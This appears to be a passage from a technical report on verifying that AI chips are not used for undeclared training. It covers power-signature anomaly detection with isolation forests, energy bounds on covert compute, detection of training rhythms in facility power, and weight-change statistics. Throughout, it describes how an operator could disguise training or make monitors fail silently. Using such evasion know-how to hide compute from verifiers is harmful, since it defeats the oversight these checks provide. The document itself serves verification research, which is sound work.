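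They see two weaknesses in this. The Operator's models, software or even chips may differ from the ones the Verifier had. The Operator can also run any code it likes, so it may be able to make training resemble something else with a modest loss of efficiency. For example, if training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%, the Operator could slow training down until it also uses 20%. Training would then take twice as long, which a state might readily accept.

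In the alternative approach, inspectors get temporary access to the code on the Operator's machines, confirm that an approved workload is running, and record its measurements. The workload can be specific, such as one version of Llama answering prompts on a cluster of 128 H100s. Afterwards, the Verifier only checks that the measurements stay close to an approved recording, and inspectors look at the code again if they don't. This should make training harder to hide, because it has to look like a particular approved workload rather than just unlike training.

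Scher and Thiergart expect a model to produce much the same chip activity whether it answers questions about sports or cybersecurity, so inspectors could make the recording with harmless prompts and never see the sensitive ones. But if content barely affects the measurements, fine-tuning on an undeclared dataset probably looks much like fine-tuning on the declared one in a signature check, as long as the model, method and batch size stay the same.

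The main cost is access. Inspectors might have to live on site with restricted communication to their home country, and they would have to look at the code again whenever the Operator introduced a workload with a new signature. Scher and Thiergart still thought the method could be ready in under two years. They left several questions open:

- which measurements to take
- how finely to define a workload
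- how much a workload's signature varies, and whether it is specific enough to distinguish that workload from others
- how often inspectors should investigate alarms, and how much access they should get when they do.

Their optimism rested on studies that had recognised computing workloads from measurements such as power draw when nobody was trying to hide anything.

Computer security researchers use a similar idea to detect malicious software. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026), a stand-in for a cryptocurrency miner drew 87.2 watts, twice as much as the idle GPU and a quarter as much as training, while the GPU's utilisation counter stayed at 0%. No legitimate workload in the study showed this pattern, so a detector could flag it without prior examples of miners. A program that copied data off the machine was harder to detect because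 the GPU drew less power than when it was idle. Detecting it also required measuring traffic between the GPU and the rest of the computer, so power alone may not be enough to detect every kind of undeclared work.

### What Kimpson recorded

Kimpson clamped a current probe around a power cable of one H200. In this set-up, the Verifier owns the probe and the Operator can't touch it, so the Operator can't forge readings the way it could with on-chip counters.

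The recordings cover 62 runs and 23.4 hours. All the AI work used the same 168-million-weight language model. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. Kimpson also recorded ordinary full fine-tuning and LoRA, training disguised in five ways, and busy work unrelated to AI. Gargiulo and Kulp had used separate five-second clips of one workload each, but Kimpson recorded continuously and could therefore test whether the check detects training that starts and stops during honest serving.

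A program cuts each recording into five-second windows and computes 25 features for each. The features measure how the current fluctuates, not how large it is. Some capture how the fluctuations are spread across frequencies, and others how their strength changes over time. Kimpson adapted the features from Gargiulo and Kulp, who had chosen theirs to separate training from inference. The detector doesn't learn from examples of training, but the choice of features still draws on what researchers already knew about training.

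The reference recording has two parts, made on different days:

- The fit consists of 680 windows (about 57 minutes) of decode, prefill and idling. The detector learns from these what declared work looks like.
- The threshold set consists of 340 windows (about 28 minutes), half decode and half idling. Kimpson used these to decide how unusual a window must be before the detector flags it.

### How an isolation forest scores a window

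The detector is an isolation forest, a method that measures how easily random cuts separate one data point from the others. Kimpson used the version in scikit-learn, a free programming library. As the documentation of scikit-learn's *IsolationForest* describes, it builds each tree as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of windows from the fit, 256 by default.
2. Pick one feature at random, and a random cutting point between the lowest and highest values of that feature in the sample. This divides the windows into two groups.
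3. Divide each group again in the same way, until every window is alone or the tree is eight levels deep.

Kimpson's forest has 500 trees. To score a new window, the program sends it down every tree and counts the cuts it passes. A window with unusual features tends to end up alone after fewer cuts than one that resembles many others. If a tree stopped with several windows in one group, the program adds an estimate of the cuts needed to separate them.

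*Hybrid Autoencoder-Isolation Forest approach for time series anomaly detection* (2026), which applies the method to a particle accelerator, gives the formula for turning the average number of cuts, E[h], into a score:

s = 2^(−E[h] / c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n.

Here n is the number of windows in the sample, H(m) is approximately ln(m) + 0.577, and c(n) is the expected number of cuts for a typical window. For 256 windows, c(n) is about 10.2, so a window that takes 10.2 cuts on average gets a score of 0.5. A window that takes 14 cuts gets 0.39, and one that takes five gets 0.71. A high score therefore means the window is unlike the declared work.

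### From a score to an alarm

The detector flags a window if its score exceeds 0.629, the 95th percentile of scores in the threshold set. This threshold corresponds to an average of just under seven cuts. If about 5% of windows also exceeded it in later use, the Verifier would get 36 flagged windows an hour from non-overlapping windows alone.

The Verifier therefore reacts only when several windows are flagged. Kimpson's monitor scores a new five-second window every second and raises an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows are flagged. The alarm ends after five unflagged windows in a row.

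This rule is less strict than it sounds, because consecutive windows overlap by four seconds. One brief disturbance in the current can fall inside five windows in a row and may set off the alarm by itself. The rule helps more against windows that slightly exceed the threshold by chance.

### How much training the check caught

The check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, and none of the five disguises lowered detection by much. Kimpson then ran the monitor over a full test day with 192 short training episodes hidden inside declared serving. The recording cut off four of them, and the monitor detected all 188 others, which lasted between 5.1 seconds and four minutes.

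The median delay was 3.0 seconds. That is about as fast as the rule can react, since it needs three flagged windows and a new window arrives every second. An alarm was already on at the start of 47 episodes, presumably left over from the episode before. Kimpson still counted these as detected, provided the check was mostly quiet between episodes, but left them out when calculating the delay.

The monitor still detected all 188 episodes when Kimpson varied the share of the threshold set above the threshold from 1% to 10%, and when the alarm rule varied from two windows in three to five in five.

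On declared work, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, all but 28 minutes of which was idling. The alarm came during idling, and at that rate there would be about ten in three and a half days, far fewer than the roughly 300 in the earlier example. The 28 minutes of serving, all of it decode, produced no alarms, but that is still statistically compatible with up to 6.3 an hour, or more than 500 in three and a half days. To show with 95% confidence that a serving GPU causes less than one false alarm a month, a Verifier would need about three months of serving without any.

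A training classifier that Kimpson fitted on the same GPU also detected all 188 episodes, so the experiment gives little reason to think that a signature check detects more. The advantage of a signature check is that the Verifier can build it without examples of training, disguised or not.

The margin between declared and undeclared work was also small. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlapped only because the first window of each decode run scored unusually high. The lowest score in the disguised run closest to declared work was 0.658. When Kimpson repeatedly resampled the threshold set to see how much the threshold might vary, the upper end of the threshold's range was 0.641. The difference corresponds to less than half a cut, so the near-perfect detection rates might not hold on a slightly different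 recording.

### Loud and silent failures

If the Operator declares decode, prefill and idling but the inspectors record only decode, the reference recording is incomplete even though nobody has cheated. Kimpson found that the consequences depend on which part is incomplete.

When both the fit and the threshold set contained only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, because idling looks nothing like decode. It also flagged every window of prefill. This monitor is useless, but the Verifier can at least see that something is wrong.

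Kimpson then kept the decode-only fit and added idling to the threshold set. Idling made up half of that set and still scored very high, because the forest had learned only from decode, so the 95th percentile rose to 0.786. The check now flagged a window only if it could be separated within about three and a half cuts. Training resembles decode more than idling does, so it stayed below the threshold, as did prefill. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

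| Work in the fit | Work in the threshold set | Threshold | Hidden training episodes | Declared idling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idling | Decode, idling | 0.629 | All 188 detected | One alarm in 8.35 hours |
| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | Alarm already on at the start of 164 of 188 | In alarm 99.97% of the time |
| Decode | Decode, idling | 0.786 | All 188 missed | No alarms |

Kimpson calls the last case a silent failure. The Verifier can't distinguish it from a working monitor on an honest Operator's chip, so months without an alarm would prove very little. A reference recording contaminated with training also causes a silent failure, because the check then misses hidden training and still raises no alarm on declared work.

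### How to get a reference recording worth trusting

The Verifier first needs to witness the recording. Kimpson made his own recordings and so could trust them, but a real Verifier has to record on the Operator's hardware, during a period when the Operator cannot train. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they are shown is the code that is running. Kimpson compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is showing that the template itself is a genuine warhead.

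Recordings should also span several sessions. In a side test, Kimpson fitted a reference to ten windows from one decode run, and repeated this for runs on three different days. On average, these references flagged 11% of the rest of their own run but 29% of decode windows from the other days. The exact figures don't mean much because ten windows is so few. The full reference, which spanned several days, flagged only five of 850 decode windows, each the first in its run. Idling was less stable. The check flagged 9% of the idle windows in the threshold set but only 0.1% of those recorded a day earlier.

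Baker and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the Verifier records the declared work on its own chips, so it doesn't need access to the Operator's. But if a short recording carries over poorly from one day to the next on a single GPU, it may carry over even less well to a different GPU in another building. Nobody seems to have tested this for a signature check.

Finally, the Verifier can test the monitor by running known training on the GPU. The working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training windows and the silently failing one flagged 0.17%, so a single test run would have exposed the failure. But ordinary training is relatively easy to distinguish from serving, so a monitor that passes may still miss training that looks more like the declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends test runs that resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training would. This brings back some of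 the guesswork the signature check was supposed to remove, because the Verifier again has to imagine how a clever Operator might hide training.

The Verifier should also hold back some recordings of each declared workload and check whether they trigger an alarm. This check can reveal a missing workload, unless something else has already raised the threshold too far.

### What an alarm means

An alarm shows that the GPU did something unlike the declared work, but not that it was training. While the GPU did undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, whereas Kimpson's training classifier never flagged training.

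A higher score doesn't mean training is more likely either. Ordinary training, disguised training and non-AI work all ended up in the same narrow range of scores, probably in part because of how isolation forests work. Every cut lies between the lowest and highest values in the sample, so once a feature is outside those values, moving it further doesn't change the score. The score can separate familiar from unfamiliar windows, but it is poor at ranking the unfamiliar ones.

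Even if the Verifier could establish that the GPU was training, that would not show that a model had changed. Kimpson recorded a run in which the program trained but discarded every update, leaving the model unchanged, and the signature check still flagged every window. The current depends on the chip's calculations, which can be nearly the same whether the program keeps or discards the result. The Verifier has to examine the weights to find out whether anyone fine-tuned a model. Kimpson treats an alarm as grounds for an investigation, much like an anomaly in nuclear inspections, and an honest Operator may well have a good explanation.

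How often an honest Operator has to explain itself depends on how complete the Declaration is. Detecting unusual behaviour is hard when the list of permitted behaviour is open-ended. Kimpson suggests that an agreement can close the list by requiring the Operator to declare every workload, so that any undeclared workload breaks the reporting rule even if it is harmless. Scher and Thiergart similarly expect a large fraction of AI chips to run a fairly small number of popular models.

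That seems realistic for a data centre that only serves a few frozen models. On a research cluster, engineers debug code, run benchmarks and try out new models every day, and each of these could set off an alarm until someone records it. Even a routine software update to a serving system might change its signature. Kimpson did not test that, and five days of recordings are too few to show how often a Verifier would need a new reference.

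The experiment also tests only the case where none of the declared work is training, as when an Operator has promised to keep a model frozen. If the Operator has instead declared a fine-tuning run, the reference has to include training, and the check has to distinguish one kind of training from another. Kimpson's results include no detection rate for that case.

### How far the result extends beyond one GPU

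Kimpson used one probe on one GPU, with a model over 400 times smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model in the nine-minute example. The larger model runs on several chips that constantly exchange data, so their current might follow quite different patterns. For the detection rates for individual windows, Kimpson counted only windows with a complete optimiser step, which many five-second windows of the nine-minute run would lack.

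An Operator with many models and varying numbers of users would also need a much larger reference recording. Kimpson showed that a single detector can accept decode, prefill and idling together, but did not test how performance changes with more workloads. Each new workload makes more patterns count as normal, so hidden training may be more likely to resemble one of them.

Prefill is a particular concern because it resembles training more than the other two kinds of declared work do. The check flagged only one of 170 prefill windows, but a low rate is expected because those windows were used to fit the check. The test day contained no declared prefill, so the false-alarm rate on new prefill is unknown.

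The measuring equipment may also have affected the result. Kimpson sampled the current without filtering out very fast fluctuations, which can then appear in the data as slower ones that weren't there. This adds at most 0.32% to the measured fluctuations during training, but when the GPU is idle and draws little current, the false signal could be up to 13 times as strong as the real one. Idle measurements help set the threshold, so different equipment could move it, and the margin was small.

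The most important missing test is the disguised LoRA that had the lowest detection rates in both classifier studies. Kimpson included ordinary LoRA but not the disguised version, and none of the simulated evaders adapted their methods to the detector. The 99.9% therefore isn't comparable with the 42.6% that Rahman and Tajdari measured, and it doesn't show that the signature check solves the problem. The signature check might do better on disguised LoRA, because it doesn't have to find the brief optimiser step if something else about the window looks unfamiliar. But it computes its features over five full seconds, and LoRA may differ very little from honest work over that time.

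## Theory and simulation of what power draw can rule out

The experiments so far tested whether measurements of a single machine reveal what kind of work it is doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculated how much undeclared computing a power reading can rule out. A second study by Kimpson and colleagues simulated whether training would show up at a facility's meter. Both methods look useful against large training runs, but a short fine-tuning run is probably too small for either.

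### Why one reading fits many workloads

To a good approximation, a chip draws

P = r × F + P₀,

where P is its power in watts, F is the number of arithmetic operations it performs per second, r is the energy each operation costs, and P₀ is the overhead, which the chip draws even when it calculates nothing.

r depends on what the chip is calculating, so the Verifier cannot simply subtract the overhead and divide by a constant to get the number of operations. Kimpson and colleagues measured r on an A100 for matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, input data and memory placement. An operation used between 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) with 8-bit integers and 19.5 picojoules with 32-bit numbers. Most of this 25-fold range comes from the number format. Changing only the input data changed r by almost a factor of two, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors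 than multiplying varied numbers. Supply voltage also affects r, but the researchers could not control it on their machine and assumed a factor of about 1.5.

Even if the Verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, r can be anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. A chip that draws 100 watts above its overhead could therefore be performing anywhere from 46 trillion to 91 trillion operations per second.

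### How much hidden work fits under a reading

The calculation assumes that the Operator can't tamper with the meter, that the meter is perfectly precise, and that the declared work really ran in the declared number format. In terms of the four subgoals described earlier, it takes 1.A for granted and deals with 2.A. It uses these quantities:

- h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up. Capacity means the number of operations the chip could perform in the whole period at its peak speed in the declared format.
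- r_hi and r_lo are the highest and lowest energy per operation that the declared work might have cost.
- r_cov is the lowest energy per operation at which hidden work could run.
- γ is the chip's peak speed in the hidden work's number format divided by its peak speed in the declared format.

Energy sets one limit. An honest Operator's chip might use as much as r_hi for every declared operation, plus the highest plausible overhead, so the Verifier has no grounds for an alarm until the total exceeds that. If the declared work actually cost only r_lo per operation and the overhead was at its lowest, the difference is available for hidden work. Dividing this energy by r_cov gives a number of operations, and dividing by capacity gives a share:

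energy limit = h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + overhead slack.

The overhead slack is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead power, divided by r_cov times the chip's peak speed.

Time sets the other limit. Declared work occupies the chip for at least a share h of the period, so hidden work has at most 1 − h left:

capacity limit = γ(1 − h).

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the bound, β, is the smaller of the two. More declared work raises the energy limit because it provides more cover for hidden work, but it lowers the capacity limit because it leaves less time for it. The worst case for the Verifier is when the two limits are equal.

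To find r_cov, the researchers ran a fixed amount of declared work in ten-second windows, added increasing amounts of other multiplication, and measured how much the energy rose per added operation. The lowest value was 0.51 picojoules, for 8-bit multiplication of zeros. The overhead varied by 41.2 watts between a cold chip and one that had just finished heavy work, including an allowance for measurement error. An A100's peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit integers. If the declared work is 16-bit and the hidden work is 8-bit, then

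energy limit = 2.14h + 0.26, and capacity limit = 2(1 − h).

These are equal at h = 0.42, where β = 1.16. A power meter on a chip declared to be 42% busy therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run twice as fast.

This is an upper bound because it assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all take their most favourable values for the Operator at the same time, which may be impossible in a real schedule. In a test on an A100, the researchers ran hidden work worth 0.41 of capacity without raising total energy enough to trigger an alarm. The true worst case on this hardware therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

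### How the bound falls from 1.16 to 0.059

The Verifier can narrow the bound by learning more about the declared work or by assuming more about the hidden work. Each row in this table keeps the restrictions from the rows above it. The last column applies the bound to 1,000 A100s over one day, using the example run of 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

| What the Verifier knows or assumes | β | Example runs that fit |
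|---|---|---|
| The declared work's number format | 1.16 | 7,400 |
| How much energy the declared work costs | 0.34 | 2,200 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two measured language-model workloads | 0.071 | 460 |
| The chip is warm and has data loaded throughout | 0.059 | 380 |

The Verifier runs the declared work again on trusted hardware (re-execution) to find out how much energy it takes. This figure differs a little from the energy used on the Operator's chip. Kimpson and colleagues found differences of 2–3% between A100s and assumed a gap of 0.05 picojoules per operation, but they did not measure other types of chip.

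Re-execution also requires knowing the Operator's clock speed, because chips change voltage and clock speed together. Without it, the bound stays at around 1, so the check gains almost nothing. The researchers suggest that an antenna near the rack might pick up the clock, but no method is ready. The three lower figures in the table therefore depend on a clock measurement that no Verifier can make yet.

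The 0.51-picojoule figure comes from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful. The next restriction instead uses measurements of a layer of a trained language model processing real text, in two configurations and mostly with 8-bit integers. Both used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, so the same spare energy is enough for about a fifth as many operations. The last step narrows the range of possible overhead, since a chip that is busy throughout the period can't have the overhead of a cold one.

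It is doubtful whether the 0.059 figure applies to fine-tuning, because training usually uses 16-bit numbers and the two measured workloads only process text, without a backward pass or an optimiser step. The calculated bound for hidden work in 16-bit format is 0.23 with re-execution, enough for about 1,500 example runs in the same setting. That bound is probably too pessimistic, since it is again based on the energy used to multiply zeros. The right number for fine-tuning may well lie between 0.059 and 0.23, but someone would have to measure it.

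### What 5.9% of a cluster can do

Taking the lowest bound at face value, the room for hidden work on 1,000 A100s in one day is

0.059 × 1,000 × (312 × 10^12) × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP,

or about 380 example runs. (This treats 8-bit integer operations as if they were FLOP.) Even a single server with eight A100s would have room for three runs a day. To rule out one run a day on the 1,000 chips, the Verifier would need a bound of about 0.016% of capacity. No restriction in the table comes close, and an ordinary error in the meter would already be larger than that.

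The bound is much more useful against large-scale training. An Operator who can hide only 5.9% of a cluster's capacity needs about 17 times as many chips as one who trains openly, or 17 times as long. That would be a serious obstacle to a run that already takes months on thousands of chips.

Multiplying by 1,000 is also a simplification. Kimpson and colleagues derive the bound for one chip and leave a facility-wide version as an open problem, because an Operator can choose how to spread the declared work over many chips. They also read the energy from a counter on the GPU. An external meter would include cooling and power-conversion losses, which would widen the range of possible overhead and raise the bound.

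### A rhythm in the building's power

The bound uses only the total energy over a period, but a power trace also shows when the energy was used. In large training runs, thousands of GPUs compute at the same time and then wait while they exchange gradients, so the building's power draw repeatedly rises and falls in a distinctive pattern. On a single busy A100, power draw varied by only a few watts, about 0.4% of the card's power, because one GPU has no others to wait for.

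A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's fluctuation occurs at each frequency. If training steps repeat once a second, the spectrum has a narrow peak, called a line, at 1 hertz (Hz). In theory, serving customers has no such fixed rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at irregular times.

For their simulated facility, Kimpson and colleagues used a model that Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, had built to study effects on the electricity grid. It alternates between a high-power and a low-power phase, with some random variation in timing and level. Fine-tuning has its own settings:

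| | Large training run | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles per second | 0.5–1.5 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Share of each cycle at high power | 55–80% | 70–90% |
| Average drop in power between phases | 30% | 80% |

In the simulation, power draw swings more slowly and much more deeply during fine-tuning, which should make fine-tuning easy to detect if nothing else were running. Ko and Zhu took the frequency range from measurements of servers during fine-tuning. They justify the 80% drop by saying that communication phases are short and use little power, but they cite no measurement for it.

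Their model also covers only the early part of a fine-tuning run. They describe the later part as high power with hardly any fluctuation, and attribute this to the lower learning rate. That explanation is hard to accept, because the chip does the same arithmetic whatever the learning rate. If the later part is flat for some other reason, it would have no line to detect.

### Following a line that moves

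A real training run doesn't keep perfect time. One slow GPU holds up all the others, and overheating or a congested network can slow a run for hours. The line in the spectrum then drifts, and a detector that looks for a sharp peak at one fixed frequency can lose it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves:

1. Cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and compute a spectrum for each.
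2. Divide the frequencies from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz into 23 bins. For every bin in every frame, compute the contrast, L = ln(power in this bin / median power of all bins in the frame).
3. Find the path through the frames, with one bin per frame, that has the highest score V.

The score is

V = (sum of L along the path − number of bins the path moves) / 36.

The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path without trying all 23^36 possibilities. A path can follow a slowly drifting line with little penalty and gain high contrast in every frame. Random fluctuations rarely continue from one frame to the next, so a path through them either has low contrast or is penalized for jumping. The detector raises an alarm if V exceeds the level that only 1% of simulated honest recordings reach.

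In the main test, with 200 simulated recordings of each kind, the tracker detected every training run when the drift was moderate and 96% when it was extreme. A detector for fixed frequencies found 98% without drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. When each reading was an average over a full second, detection fell to 32%, because that averaging largely cancels out a one-second cycle.

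In the researchers' simulations of disguised training, the Verifier detected training in as few as 27% of five-minute recordings, but caught at least 87% of runs that lasted a whole day. The higher rate would not apply to a fine-tuning run that takes only nine minutes.

The tracker can also misclassify other work as training. An extended version, which combines the tracker's score with other features of the trace, labelled each of five simulated loads as training at least 97% of the time, though none was genuine training. The loads included customer requests that arrived in regular bursts and a program that trained but discarded the update.

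### Why the tracker is not aimed at fine-tuning

The simulation compares two versions of a data centre. In both, one main job takes 90% of the peak AI load. That job is serving customers in the honest version and a large training run in the other. The remaining 10% is the same in both versions, with four small training runs sharing 5% and four fine-tuning runs sharing the other 5%. Each fine-tuning run therefore takes 1.25% of the load and is part of the permitted background.

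The researchers set the alarm threshold with this background present, so the tracker should not raise an alarm for fine-tuning at this scale. A fifth, undeclared fine-tuning run would look like a slight increase in the background. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a facility may have permission to fine-tune, and that the tracker cannot identify which run a line belongs to or how large the run is. Estimating the size would require measuring total energy, which gives only the weak bound described above.

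An Operator may instead have declared that nothing on the site trains at all. Any line would then be suspicious, and the Verifier could in principle use the tracker to look for fine-tuning. The nine-minute example run suggests several difficulties:

- On 64 of 1,000 A100s, it would account for about 6% of the load. The smallest share at which the researchers tested the tracker on a training run was 20%.
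- It takes an optimiser step every seven seconds, a rhythm of about 0.14 Hz. This is below the tracker's search band and below the range that the model assumes for fine-tuning. The Verifier could extend the band downwards, but would need longer frames.
- It fills one five-minute recording at most. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a Verifier who reacts to single recordings would get about three false alarms a day.

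The model also has no separate settings for reinforcement learning, whose long stretches of text generation could give it quite a different rhythm.

### What measurements from real facilities show

Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real facility to test the tracker on, and Ko and Zhu had none when they built their model. Ko and Zhu report that their model's power curves resemble published traces and that researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta found them realistic, but neither is a quantitative test. They describe the 90% share for the main job as an educated estimate. The model of serving has even less support, because Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves and did not compare it with measured traces. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides a public dataset of GPU power over time that may help with such comparisons, but notes that data on how AI power use changes over time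 remain limited.

Measurements from the grid confirm that a rhythm can be visible outside the building. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, reviews a roughly year-long record from Dominion, a utility in Virginia. It contained a power cycle of about 0.40 Hz that at first looked like a grid stability problem but was traced, using the measurements, to data centre workloads. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) presents real power traces from large-scale training with slow, repeated swings, as the model predicts. Training can also have faster fluctuations, between 5 and 30 Hz, which the model is not designed to reproduce.

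A frequency of 0.40 Hz lies within the model's range for fine-tuning and outside its range for large training runs. But nothing in Dominion's record identifies the jobs, so the match doesn't establish that they were fine-tuning. Large training runs can also be slower than the model assumes. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements in which their power swings repeat anywhere from once a second to once every few tens of seconds. The frequency alone therefore can't distinguish fine-tuning from other training, and the tracker's search band may miss some large runs.

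Hardware can produce its own rhythms in power draw. Kimpson and colleagues found a fluctuation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz on a single A100, caused by the card's power management and within the model's range for fine-tuning. This fluctuation should matter less at a facility's meter, because it is out of step across cards, whereas training keeps their power draw in step. Cheerla describes an oscillation at 14.7 to 14.8 Hz that lasted two hours and came from a data centre's backup power equipment. That is far above the search band, but a meter that takes two readings a second could record it as a false rhythm of 0.7 to 0.8 Hz unless it filters out fast changes first.

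The rhythm may also become weaker at the meter for reasons unrelated to verification. Large power swings can destabilize the grid, and Cheerla reports that Southern Company, an American utility, limits them to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* estimates that the power of a training run on 100,000 H100s would swing by about 67 megawatts. The component at the main frequency would have an amplitude of about 25 megawatts. That exceeds the limit, so the owner might have to install batteries or other equipment to smooth the load. The power of a run on 64 H100s would swing by only about 43 kilowatts, and the smoothing could remove that swing entirely. The Verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips, which may mean one in every rack.

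## Measurements of how fine-tuning changes a model's weights

A power meter can't show which model a training run changed, so the Verifier also needs copies of the weights from before and after the run. If the Operator declared the model frozen, the Verifier only needs to compare fingerprints of the two copies. If the Operator declared some fine-tuning, the weights should differ, and the Verifier has to determine whether the declared training would produce that difference.

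Researchers have measured how fine-tuning changes weights mostly for other purposes, such as making training cheaper or finding hidden behaviour in downloaded models. These measurements can reveal a lot about a model's training history. But the amount of change depends so heavily on settings such as the learning rate that no single threshold separates declared from undeclared training.

### Six statistics

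If a weight matrix is W₀ at the earlier checkpoint and W₁ at the later one, its change is ΔW = W₁ − W₀. Even a small language model has over a hundred weight matrices, so researchers usually compute a statistic for each one and report the average or the largest value.

- The Frobenius distance, ‖ΔW‖, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of ΔW. Dividing it by ‖W₀‖ gives the relative distance. Both measure how far the weights moved, but not in which direction.
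- Sparsity is the share of weights that are the same in both checkpoints.
- Rank is the number of independent directions in ΔW. A matrix of rank one is a single column multiplied by a single row.
- The singular vectors break ΔW down into such rank-one pieces, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with the strongest first. An input that points along v₁ gets an extra output along u₁, and σ₁ sets how large it is.
- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov or KS distance compares the two sets of weights without regard to their positions. For every value x, take the share of weights below x before and after training. The KS distance is the largest gap between these shares. Swapping two weights changes the model but not this distance.
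- Kurtosis measures how many extreme values a set of weights contains. It is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and outliers raise it. Unlike the other five, it describes a single checkpoint.

### A worked example

Suppose W₀ has the rows (2, −1) and (4, 2), and after fine-tuning W₁ has the rows (2.02, −0.99) and (4.04, 2.02). Then ΔW has the rows (0.02, 0.01) and (0.04, 0.02), and

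‖ΔW‖ = √(0.02² + 0.01² + 0.04² + 0.02²) = 0.05

‖W₀‖ = √(2² + 1² + 4² + 2²) = 5

relative distance = 0.05 / 5 = 1%.

The second row of ΔW is exactly twice the first, so ΔW has rank one. It is the column (1, 2) multiplied by the row (0.02, 0.01), which is what LoRA with a rank of 1 would produce. How much the output changes depends on the input. It changes by (0.05, 0.10) for the input (2, 1) and not at all for (1, −2).

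Now suppose the Operator saves W₁ in bfloat16, the 16-bit number format that most developers use for language models. It keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the saved rows are (2.015625, −0.98828125) and (4.03125, 2.015625). The second row of the difference is no longer exactly twice the first, and the rank is suddenly two. The new direction is only about 8% as strong as the original one. A softer measure, the stable rank, reflects this better:

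stable rank = ‖ΔW‖² / σ₁².

Here it is 1.006, while a plain count of directions gives 2. In real models, rounding similarly distorts both the measured rank and the share of weights that changed.

### Does reinforcement learning leave most weights alone?

Reinforcement learning, already hard to tell from serving on the hardware, also seems to change surprisingly few weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of its weights through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. (The category is broad. It includes DPO, which trains a model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers.)

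The researchers then repeated two of the training runs but froze every weight that hadn't changed the first time. Each rerun produced almost the same model as the original run, with no weight differing by more than 0.0001. They think so few weights changed mainly because the training data resembles what the model would have written anyway.

However, they counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. In bfloat16, the gap between neighbouring values depends on their size. For a weight of about 0.001 the gap is 0.0000076, so the weight could move to a neighbouring value and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used a relative tolerance, which in effect checks whether the stored bits are the same. On a mostly newer set of models, they still found a contrast, though a smaller one, with 36–92% of weights unchanged after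 reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

Sparsity also depends on the learning rate. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate for reinforcement learning, most of the sparsity disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain how this can happen in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. They trained models with up to seven billion weights and found that about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% were the same before and after the step when converted to bfloat16.

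A change has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to show up in bfloat16. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. With a learning rate of 0.000003, Adam typically moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so the weight would have to move in the same direction for about 26 steps before its bfloat16 value changed. Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where these small changes add up, but the 16-bit copy used to serve users stays the same in the meantime.

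Supervised fine-tuning also looks sparse under the right conditions, as this explanation predicts. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fine-tuned two small language models without reinforcement learning. In a first round, the weights themselves were in bfloat16, and 77–98% of them never changed, whereas practically all of them changed with 32-bit weights.

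| Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, Mukherjee and colleagues | 68.5–96% |
| Reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues | 36–92% |
| Supervised, Mukherjee and colleagues | 6–15% |
| Supervised, Zhu and colleagues | 0.6–18.8% |
| Small fine-tunes with 16-bit weights, Altaf | 77–98% |
| Small fine-tunes with 32-bit weights, Altaf | at most 0.001% |

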